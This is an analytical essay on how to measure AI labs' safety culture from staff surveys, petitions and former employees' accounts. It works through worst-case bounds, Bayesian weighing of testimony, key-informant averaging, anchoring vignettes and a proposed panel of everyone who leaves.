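If a lab asked its staff about safety and published the answers, they might still be too favourable. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) considers this problem in a related case, where an outside reviewer checks whether a company follows its own safety policy and needs the company's employees to be candid. The paper draws mostly on research into auditing in other industries, so it describes what might happen at an AI lab, not what has been observed there.

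They suggest anonymous surveys as one remedy. But anonymity works only against some of the reasons for silence that they identify:

| Reason for holding back | Remedy that Homewood and colleagues suggest | Would anonymity alone be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Fear that managers or colleagues will retaliate | Anonymous reports or surveys, private interviews, whistleblower protection | Yes, if staff believe in it |
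| Belief that speaking up changes nothing | None aimed at this directly | No |
| Wish to protect high pay, or a reward the whole group shares | Bonuses for compliance and penalties for breaking the rules | No |
| Fear of breaching a confidentiality agreement | Explain what the agreement covers and what staff should share | Only partly |
| Fear that recorded concerns will make the company liable | Explain exactly what staff's legal obligations are | No |

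Shared rewards are probably the biggest obstacle to honest survey answers at a lab that is about to sell shares to the public. Homewood and colleagues cite a study in which employees sometimes lied as a group when they would all share the reward, and they suggest that a model launch or a rising company valuation could be such a reward. Even if the answers were anonymous, an employee with unsold shares would lose money if bad survey results lowered the company's value, while a former employee who has sold their shares would not. The current employee may also feel that a harsh answer would cost colleagues their savings.

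Fear of liability has a similar effect. If a survey shows that staff knew about a hazard and the company did nothing, a lawyer could later use it as evidence of negligence. An employee who thinks the company is mostly trying hard might therefore avoid putting the worst example in writing.

Staff also have to believe that a survey is anonymous, which is hard when their teams are small. Outsiders running a survey need to check that respondents really work at a lab, and every check reveals something about the person. AIWI promises respondents that it collects no metadata, yet its list of safeguards against impostors includes monitoring "metadata on survey completion" and odd patterns of navigation. The two may be consistent, for example if AIWI looks only at timing and can't link it to a person. But people who know a lot about data security are especially likely to notice the discrepancy and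 close the page.

Homewood and colleagues recommend private interviews that are "credibly anonymous" and build trust over time. They cite research showing that employees sometimes tell an outside reviewer things they have not told senior management. They add that documents such as organisation charts and published policies give no insight into safety culture, while talking to staff and watching them work can reveal unwritten habits. But reviewers who rely on written messages may miss frank conversations that staff have moved elsewhere. In September, according to The New York Times, lab employees were discussing Coxon's resignation in encrypted chats and at private dinners.

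Explaining the confidentiality agreements is probably the easiest remedy. A lab could tell its staff in writing that they may answer a named researcher's questions about safety, and list what they must leave out. An offer of anonymity would then do more to encourage honest answers, because staff would know they were allowed to give them.

### From names to numbers

To estimate from a petition how common a view is, we need to know what share of the people who hold it signed. Glass.ai, the firm that tried to count safety staff, put the workforce of four leading labs at a little over 11,000, and 1,300 signatures are about 12% of that. If everyone who agreed with *Pacing the Frontier* signed it, 12% of staff agree. If half of them signed, 24% agree, and if one in eight did, 95% agree. These estimates are rough, since the signatories include people from Meta, which Glass.ai did not count, and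 the labs have probably grown.

How many employees sign a public appeal depends heavily on the circumstances, so signing rates don't directly measure how much they care about an issue. OpenAI's staff signed the 2023 letter asking for Sam Altman's return at eight times the rate at which lab employees signed the call to slow AI down.

Quoted sources are even less informative about how common a view is. Suppose two labs have 10,000 employees between them. If 1% think their executives are out of touch, a reporter has 100 potential sources, and if half do, there are 5,000. A good reporter could find two dozen in either case. The number of sources shows how hard the reporter worked. Reporters use several because that makes it unlikely that someone invented the story.

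Combining the collections would not help, because many of the same people appear in them. Nanda and Kokotajlo both signed the 2024 letter asking labs to allow criticism, and both appear on frominside.ai. Hubinger's posts feature in nearly every account of Coxon's resignation. Two of The New York Times' sources said colleagues joked that they had lost count of the open letters they had signed. Ten such collections might include the same few hundred active people many times and still miss most of the staff.

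Many people who stayed, including some of the most senior, share the leavers' belief that AI could be catastrophic, though nobody can give a percentage. Some, such as Marks, also accept the leavers' explanation of why the labs keep racing. There is far less evidence that those who stayed agree that their own lab behaves irresponsibly. That accusation comes mostly from people who have left and from anonymous sources, and no current Anthropic employee seems to have repeated it under their own name.

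One explanation is that those who stayed are censoring themselves. Another is that they disagree with those who left, since people who think their employer is irresponsible have a good reason to leave. Zarkesh's letter suggests a third. He had reservations when he quit, but he writes that he didn't see how much of his reasoning was motivated until he had left and had hundreds of conversations with people elsewhere. In a survey during his last month at Anthropic, he might sincerely have given a milder answer. But the people he talked to afterwards had their own biases, so his later answer isn't necessarily more accurate.

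## How to weigh leavers' accounts against staff surveys

No lab's current and former employees have answered the same questions about it, so nobody can yet combine their answers. An invented example shows how a researcher could do so and how much trust the result would deserve. In one year, 1,000 people work at Lab A, of whom 850 stay and 150 leave.

### How many people think well of the lab

At the end of the year, Lab A asks its staff whether it gives safety enough weight when safety conflicts with a launch date. Of the 850 stayers, 510 answer, and 408 of those (80%) say yes. The lab would probably be happy to publish that result.

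The researcher wants the share among everyone who worked there that year, because the leavers saw the same launches. She has no answers from the other 340 stayers or from the 150 leavers. If all 490 would have said no, the true share is 408 out of 1,000, or 40.8%. If all would have said yes, it is 898, or 89.8%. She can't rule out anything in between from the answers she has.

Economists call these limits worst-case bounds. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, gives the general rule that if a share r of the population answers, and a share f of those answers are favourable, the true share lies between r × f and r × f + (1 − r). At Lab A, r is 0.51 and f is 0.8. The gap between the limits is 1 − r, the share of people who didn't answer. Sampling error shrinks as a survey grows, but this gap doesn't, so a lab of 100,000 people with the same response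 rate would have the same 49-point gap.

If six leavers write in published essays that Lab A neglects safety, six unknown answers become noes. This lowers the top of the range from 89.8% to 89.2% and leaves the bottom unchanged. The six may be right about everything, but their essays are almost no evidence of how common their view is.

Asking all 150 leavers the survey question is more useful. Suppose 90 reply, including the six critics, and 36 say yes. The researcher then has 444 favourable answers and 400 unknown ones, so the favourable share could be anywhere from 44.4% to 84.4%. Silent stayers account for 34 points of that 40-point gap and silent leavers for six. If she can follow up with only one group, it should be the stayers. Getting answers from half of the silent stayers would narrow the gap by 17 points, while getting answers from every silent leaver would narrow it by six.

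The leavers' replies matter more for what they suggest about everyone else. Only 40% of the leavers who replied were favourable, compared with 80% of the stayers, so opinions at Lab A are clearly linked to decisions to leave. They may also be linked to decisions to ignore a survey. Survey designers usually weight the replies as if people had stayed silent at random, an assumption that *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance under Survey Nonresponse with Panel Data* (2024) calls implausible for voluntary surveys. At Lab A, that assumption would mean that 80% of all stayers and 40% of all leavers are favourable, or 74% overall, a figure that depends on a guess about the 400 people who did not reply.

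#### Assumptions that narrow the range

A researcher can assume nothing about silence, assume it is random, or choose from many assumptions in between. Stronger assumptions give sharper but less believable conclusions, a trade-off Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility. The researcher therefore needs assumptions that both the lab and its critics could accept.

One option is to separate nonrespondents by why they didn't respond. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) does this for a study of HIV in Malawi. It treats results that were missing because of careless data collection, or because people had moved away, as unrelated to infection, and keeps worst-case bounds for the rest. If a mailing error had kept Lab A's survey from a random 140 of the silent stayers, the researcher could assume that 80% of them would have said yes. The range would narrow to between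 55.6% and 81.6%.

She could instead assume that people who didn't reply are at least as favourable as the leavers who replied and at most as favourable as the stayers who replied. That gives a range of 60.4% to 76.4%. The lab might reject the upper limit, because contented staff may ignore surveys when they have nothing to report.

Several surveys can also narrow the range if opinion was the same when each took place. Manski's example is three doctors whose patients' survival rates must lie between 40% and 70%, 20% and 60%, and 50% and 100%. If the true rate is the same for all three, it must lie between 50% and 60%, where the ranges overlap. At a lab, this means assuming opinion did not change between, say, a spring survey and an autumn one, which is hard to believe of a company that has just had a controversial launch.

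| What the researcher uses | Lowest possible share | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|
| Stayers' replies | 40.8% | 89.8% |
| Stayers' replies and six public critics | 40.8% | 89.2% |
| Stayers' and leavers' replies | 44.4% | 84.4% |
| The same replies, and 140 stayers missed the survey at random | 55.6% | 81.6% |
| The same replies, and silent people fall between the two groups that replied | 60.4% | 76.4% |
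| The same replies, and all silence is random within each group | 74.0% | 74.0% |

Worst-case bounds have never been popular. According to Manski, the statistician William Cochran helped propose a similarly cautious treatment of nonresponse in 1954, but by 1977 he thought the possible errors it gave were too large to be useful. *Bounding MrP* (2026), which uses bounds to estimate regional opinion, suggests that political scientists may avoid them for the same reason. Its own bounds for Swiss referendums and American views on same-sex marriage were narrow, however.

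Lab A's bounds are wide but still useful for some questions. At least 156 of the 1,000 people (102 stayers and 54 leavers) think the lab gives safety too little weight, whatever the silent people think. That is enough for a regulator that would investigate if one person in ten said this. The bounds are much less useful for ranking labs. Without further assumptions, the researcher could place a rival above Lab A only if the bottom of the rival's range were higher than 84.4%, the top of Lab A's range.

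The bounds also depend on every answer being sincere. If a tenth of the stayers who said yes didn't mean it, perhaps because they had shares to sell, the lower bound would fall from 44.4% to about 40.3%.

### Whether a particular event happened

Now suppose the researcher wants to know whether managers at Lab A cut a safety test short before the spring launch. She needs to find people who were in the room and judge how much their word is worth. The likelihood ratio, applied earlier to the OpenAI dismissals, is the right tool for this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) sets out the rule, a form of Bayes' theorem, in terms of odds:

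odds after the evidence = likelihood ratio × odds before the evidence

Before hearing from anyone, she thinks there is a 20% chance that managers cut the test short, or odds of 1 to 4. Then a leaver who was there alleges that they did. Suppose this leaver would say so with probability 0.30 if it had happened, since most people keep quiet, and 0.05 if it hadn't, since people misunderstand, misremember and sometimes lie. The likelihood ratio is 6, so the odds become 6 to 4, or 60%. Concluding from the 0.05 that the leaver is 95% likely to be right would ignore how unlikely the event seemed beforehand, a mistake the encyclopedia calls the prosecutor's fallacy.

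| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the event happened |
|---|---|---|
| One leaver alleges it | 6 | 60% |
| A second, independent leaver also alleges it | 6, then 6 again | 90% |
| The second leaver only repeats what the first one said | 6, then 1 | 60% |
| The second leaver was there too, but read the first one's account before speaking | 6, then perhaps 1.5 | 69% |
| One leaver with a grievance alleges it | 2 | 33% |

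Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the witnesses are independent. The encyclopedia describes the case of Sally Clark, an Englishwoman whose two baby sons died. A paediatrician testified that the chance of one cot death in such a family was 1 in 8,543, and squared it to get about 1 in 73 million for two. But a family that has had one cot death may be more likely to have another, for genetic or environmental reasons. A jury convicted Clark of murder, and she later won her appeal.

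If all six of Lab A's critics had been in the room and independently alleged that managers cut the test short, the odds that they did would be more than 11,000 to 1. If five of the critics had heard it from the sixth, the chance would still be 60%, the same as with one account. The six essays barely moved the range for staff opinion. They could almost settle what happened at one launch, but only if the researcher finds out how each author knows.

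In the grievance row, anger is assumed to triple the chance of a false allegation, from 0.05 to 0.15, and to have no effect on the chance of a true one. That probably discounts angry leavers' accounts too much, because anger also leads people to talk about things that did happen. If anger also doubled the chance of a true allegation, the ratio would be 4 and the result 50%.

Nobody knows the real values of any of these probabilities. According to the encyclopedia, applying probability to evidence in this way remains a minority view among legal scholars, and critics object that the numbers are hard to choose. A researcher can try several. With the same witness, a starting probability of 10% rises to 40%, and one of 40% rises to 80%. She shouldn't publish any of these results as the probability that Lab A cut the test short. The method is more useful for deciding what evidence to look for next,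 and here it favours a second witness who has never spoken to the first over five who have.

#### What a gag does to silence

Suppose Lab A makes its leavers sign a contract that forbids criticism, and this makes them ten times less likely to make any allegation, true or false. An allegation is then as credible as before, since 0.03 divided by 0.005 is still 6. But the silence of people who were in the room becomes nearly worthless as evidence:

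| | Free to speak | Gagged |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a witness alleges the event if it happened | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Chance that a witness alleges it if it didn't happen | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Likelihood ratio of an allegation | 6 | 6 |
| Likelihood ratio of silence | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| Chance that it happened if one witness stays silent | 16% | just under 20% |
| Chance that it happened if five independent witnesses stay silent | 5% | 18% |
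| Chance that it happened if one of the five alleges it and four stay silent | 31% | 58% |

The last row shows that a lone critic is more believable at a lab that stops people from speaking out. If four colleagues were free to back up the allegation and none did, their silence counts against it, but if they risked losing their shares by speaking, that risk is an obvious reason for their silence.

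The gag might deter true allegations more than false ones, because a true account of a shortened test reveals confidential information and an invented one doesn't. If it cut true allegations tenfold and false ones only fivefold, the ratio would fall to 3 and the chance after one allegation to 43%. But people who risk their savings may check their facts first, which would push the ratio up.

Young, Madsen and Yousefi (2023) argue in *The Epistemic Weight of Silence* that silence is informative when a person wants to make a claim but is reluctant to say something untrue. They asked 325 British adults what to conclude when a politician ignored a question about whether a tax reform had worked. Participants took silence as a sign that the answer was bad for the politician, especially if the politician was the finance minister or was speaking in parliament, where lying was illegal. A Bayesian model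 closely predicted their conclusions, though this shows how people reason about silence, not whether they are right.

The same reasoning applies to Lab A's critics. If a critic was present for the spring launch and has published 5,000 words on everything wrong with the lab without mentioning a shortened test, the omission is decent evidence that no test was shortened. Silence from leavers who worked on the payroll system is not evidence, because they would have had nothing to say about testing either way.

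### Ratings by people placed to see

A score for Lab A's safety culture needs more than one key informant. Kumar, Stern and Anderson (1993), in *Conducting interorganizational research using key informants*, found that researchers tended to rely on a single informant, although methodologists had long recommended several. They suggested that the difficulty of choosing informants and getting their accounts to agree may have discouraged researchers from using more.

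Relying on one informant can be a serious mistake. *Using single informants to study group choice* examines 104 group purchasing decisions in organisations. A model that applied majority rule to several members' views predicted the decisions significantly better than one that relied on a single member. A product launch is also a group decision, so even a senior leaver may misjudge how the lab reached it.

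The researcher should write a rule for choosing raters before she knows anybody's opinions. At Lab A, the rule might be to ask everyone who attended at least three launch reviews and left in the past 18 months. For each question, she should also ask whether the person was in a position to know the answer, and drop the replies of those who weren't. A former biosecurity tester may know exactly how long her tests took but nothing about how managers treated the security team.

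#### What averaging can and can't fix

Psychologists use the Spearman-Brown formula to work out how reliable an average is. If one rater's scores have a reliability of r, the average of k raters has a reliability of kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). For example, if a single leaver's rating has a reliability of 0.3, so that 70% of the variation is noise, the average has a reliability of 0.56 with three leavers, 0.81 with ten and 0.90 with twenty. The gains from adding raters shrink quickly.

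Ten raters per lab would make a much fairer test of an outside index. If the index again has a reliability of 0.8 and noise is its only flaw, it would correlate with the ratings at about 0.81 instead of 0.63. With nine labs, it would pass the significance test about three-quarters of the time instead of half. This would take 90 well-placed leavers, and some labs may not have ten.

The formula assumes that the raters' errors are unrelated, so averaging doesn't remove a bias they share. If Lab A deserves 3.5 out of 5 and every leaver marks it down by half a point, adding more leavers only brings the average closer to 3.0. Shared gossip also makes raters from the same lab agree with each other. The formula counts that agreement as reliability, so the ratings look more reliable as the leavers become less independent.

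When informants disagree, the researcher has to decide how to combine their answers. *Informants in Organizational Marketing Research* (van Bruggen, Lilien and Kacker, 2000) studies this problem using a simulated market. The researcher could take a simple average, or she could give more weight to informants who prove accurate on matters she can check. *What drives key informant accuracy?*, which analyses 127 studies, reports that organisational researchers increasingly compare informants' answers with other sources. At Lab A, she could ask each rater for the month of the last launch and whether the lab published a safety report with it. Someone who gets both wrong may still be a good judge of the culture, but she should trust that person's memory of the testing schedule less.

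#### How well people remember

Leavers have to rate the past from memory, which may be poor or self-serving. Golden (1992), in *The Past Is the Past or Is It*, asked chief executives to describe their firms' current strategies, then asked them two years later what those strategies had been. In 58% of cases the later account didn't match the earlier one, which Golden had validated. The errors seemed systematic, and he suggested that the executives had either forgotten or wanted to make their past behaviour look better. Leavers might instead make their old employer look worse.

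Miller, Cardinal and Glick (1997), in *Retrospective reports in organizational research*, re-examined Golden's study and found the situation "not so dire". They thought researchers could use retrospective reports if the questions were reliable and valid enough, and that such reports should "neither be rejected nor used indiscriminately". Their condition matters because a vague question produces mismatches even if nobody forgets anything. If executives choose one of four descriptions of their strategy and pick the right one 80% of the time on each occasion, their two answers would differ about 35% of the time even with perfect memory. That could explain much of the 58% mismatch Golden found, but not all of it, especially as he had checked the first answers. Golden objected in *Further remarks on retrospective accounts in organizational and strategic management research* (1997) that the three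 had not fully represented his research.

Both sides' findings favour asking leavers soon after they leave, and about concrete things. Safety culture, like strategy, is a matter of interpretation. The Soviet emigrants still remembered the size of their flats well several years later, and a former tester is more likely to recall how many days she had for testing than how committed her managers seemed.

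### Comparing labs whose people have different standards

Suppose leavers give Lab A an average of 2.8 out of 5 and Lab B an average of 3.4. Lab B may have the better culture, or Lab A may hire people who are harder to please. Ratings from people who have worked at both labs, as Jacob Coxon has at OpenAI and Anthropic, help to separate the two explanations. If five people who have worked at both Lab A and Lab B give them averages of 3.0 and 2.9, the original gap probably comes from differences between the raters.

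Political scientists already use this device. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) describes studies that compare scores between the two chambers of Congress through legislators who served in both, and compare courts through justices who sat on more than one. King and colleagues warn that politicians' strategic behaviour makes these comparisons imperfect.

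Shared raters at AI labs, meaning people who have worked at both labs being compared, have similar flaws. Most people who move from Lab A to Lab B prefer Lab B, so the researcher needs people who moved in each direction. Someone who still works at Lab B can freely criticise only Lab A, so the best raters have left both. Few people will qualify, and five are not enough. If the differences between each rater's scores for the two labs have a standard deviation of one point, the margin of error on the average difference is about 1.2 points either way with five raters. Cutting it to 0.3 would take about 45.

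#### Anchoring vignettes

Anchoring vignettes don't need shared raters. The researcher asks everyone to rate the same short description of an imaginary case, using the scale they use for their own lab. If people rate the case differently, they must be using the scale differently. *Anchoring Vignettes* (2009), a guide to the method, notes that researchers can check some survey answers against outside records, such as using the public register to check whether people who say they voted did so. Vignettes help where no such record exists, as with safety culture.

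King and colleagues tested the method by asking 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. The Mexicans reported having less say, although they had recently voted a long-ruling party out of power and nothing like that had happened in China. Respondents also rated how much say five imaginary people without clean drinking water had, from Alison, whose candidate was about to win an election, to Moses, who could not vote and suffered in silence. About 40% of the Chinese respondents rated their own say below Moses's. When King and colleagues scored respondents relative to their ratings of the imaginary people, the Mexicans scored higher than the Chinese.

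A vignette for lab staff might read:

> Priya tests models for an AI company that plans to launch a new model on Monday. On Friday she finds that the model sometimes gives detailed help with making a dangerous pathogen, and she asks for two more weeks to study it. Her manager agrees to a three-day delay. The company adds a filter, launches on Thursday and describes the problem in its published safety report.

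Respondents rate how well a company treats safety when it conflicts with a launch date, from 1 (very badly) to 5 (very well). They rate their own lab first, as King and colleagues recommend, and then Priya's company. The researcher records whether they rate their own lab lower than, the same as or higher than Priya's company.

| | Own lab | Priya's company | Own lab compared with Priya's company |
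|---|---|---|---|
| Leaver from Lab A | 3 | 2 | Above |
| Leaver from Lab B | 4 | 4 | Level |

Lab B has the better raw scores, but Lab A, whose leaver has higher standards, does better in the comparison with Priya's company. One vignette gives only three possible results. J vignettes that everyone ranks in the same order give 2J + 1, so five give 11.

The method depends on two assumptions. The first, which King and colleagues call response consistency, is that people use the scale in the same way for the vignette and for their own situation. Someone who is angry with Lab A may judge it more harshly than a stranger's company for the same conduct, so vignettes can correct for high standards but not for a grudge. The second, vignette equivalence, is that everybody understands the story in the same way. A biologist may picture a far more dangerous answer about the pathogen than a web developer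 would, so each vignette has to state plainly how bad the problem is. *Improving Anchoring Vignette Methodology in Health Surveys with Image Vignettes* found that differences in how groups interpreted the same vignette remained a challenge, even with pictures instead of text.

### A panel of everyone who leaves

A lab that wanted usable evidence from its leavers could set up a permanent panel. Each rule in this specification addresses a weakness in the evidence that exists now:

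| Part of the design | Rule | Weakness it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| People | Ask everyone who leaves, including contractors and people the lab dismissed | Public critics are a tiny, self-selected group |
| Timing | Ask 3 months after departure and again at 18 months | People are polite on their last day and forget over the years |
| Period | Ask about the last normal period, before they thought seriously of leaving | The final weeks are unusual |
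| Interviewer | Use an outside body that never gives the lab names or individual answers | Leavers fear lawyers and want references |
| Questions | Use the exact wording of the staff survey, plus vignettes and a few questions about specific launches | Nobody can compare leavers with stayers |
| Permission | Give every leaver a written release listing what they may tell the outside body | Contracts distort ratings and make silence uninformative |
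| Results | Publish how many people the body asked and how many replied, the worst-case bounds, and answers by team and by manner of leaving | Averages hide who answered and why they left |

If the outside body also ran the staff survey, it could compare a person's last answer as an employee with their first answer as a leaver about the same period. This would be Golden's design applied to a lab. If people who gave Lab A a 4 while they worked there typically gave the same months a 2 after leaving, the body would have a direct estimate of how much leaving changes answers, though it still wouldn't know which answer was right. It would need a code that links the two answers, and some staff would be more guarded if they knew the code existed.

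The lab would have to supply the list of leavers, and it might omit some. The body could check the list against LinkedIn profiles, much as Glass.ai did to count safety staff.

Breaking down the published results by both team and manner of leaving could identify individuals. If Lab A's 90 replies came from five teams and people had left in three ways (resignation, dismissal or the end of a contract), a table combining the two would have 15 cells with an average of six people each. Some cells would contain only one person, whose former manager could guess who it was. The body should publish the two breakdowns separately and suppress any group smaller than five.

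#### Who would run it

Homewood and colleagues compare six kinds of organisation that could review whether a lab follows its safety framework, and none is strong on every criterion. The big accounting firms handle sensitive information well but know little about frontier AI. AI evaluation groups such as METR know the technology but have never carried out compliance reviews. Law firms are skilled at interviewing, and in many jurisdictions legal privilege can protect what people tell them.

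Running a panel of leavers takes less technical knowledge than such a review, but more skill at interviewing and keeping secrets. A law firm seems to suit that work, but if the lab hired it, the firm would owe its duties to the lab, which could use legal privilege to keep embarrassing results private. Evaluation groups need the labs' cooperation to test models, so leavers might wonder how frank the published results would be. The best choice would probably be a university survey institute with a technical adviser, paid in advance for several years.

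#### What it would cost

The questionnaires would take little time to fill in. If all 150 leavers spent half an hour on each of their two questionnaires and all 850 stayers spent 15 minutes on theirs, the total would be about 360 hours, or nine weeks of one employee's time. The outside body's fee, the lawyers who write the releases and the staff who vet the body's security would cost far more than that time. Much of that spending doesn't depend on the number of leavers, so a lab of 100 people would pay nearly as much as Lab A for much less information.

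The lab would also lose the ability to use contracts to stop leavers from describing launches to the outside body, and it couldn't withdraw the questions after a bad year without people noticing.

#### What a lab would object to

A lab would probably object first, and fairly, that its leavers are biased. Unlike a newspaper essay, though, the panel measures that bias. It would hear from people who left because of a partner's job as well as those who resigned in protest, and it could compare both groups with staff who answered the same questions.

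Security is a more serious objection. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public firms between 2000 and 2020. A file describing the weaknesses of a lab's testing would be valuable to a thief. The body can reduce the danger by asking how long a test lasted and who could stop a launch, but not what the test found. It can also store names apart from answers, as the Soviet Interview Project did. But a lab could reasonably refuse to let leavers say anything about unreleased models, and the panel would then miss some of the most recent conflicts.

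A lab might also fear being the only one with published results. If Lab A reports that 60% of the leavers who replied think it neglects safety and Lab B reports nothing, journalists will write about Lab A. Several labs could start together and publish on the same day, or the body could publish only combined results for the first two years. Combined results would protect the labs but couldn't serve as a criterion for individual labs' scores, so they would only be useful as a first step.

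Once the results affected a lab's reputation, the lab would also have a reason to improve them without improving its safety culture. Generous severance or warm farewell interviews might be enough to make leavers complain less. Vignettes wouldn't catch this, because goodwill affects how leavers rate their old lab but not how they rate Priya's lab in the vignette. Questions about specific launches are harder to influence, because a grateful leaver might raise a rating from 3 to 4 but is less likely to report four days of testing as ten.
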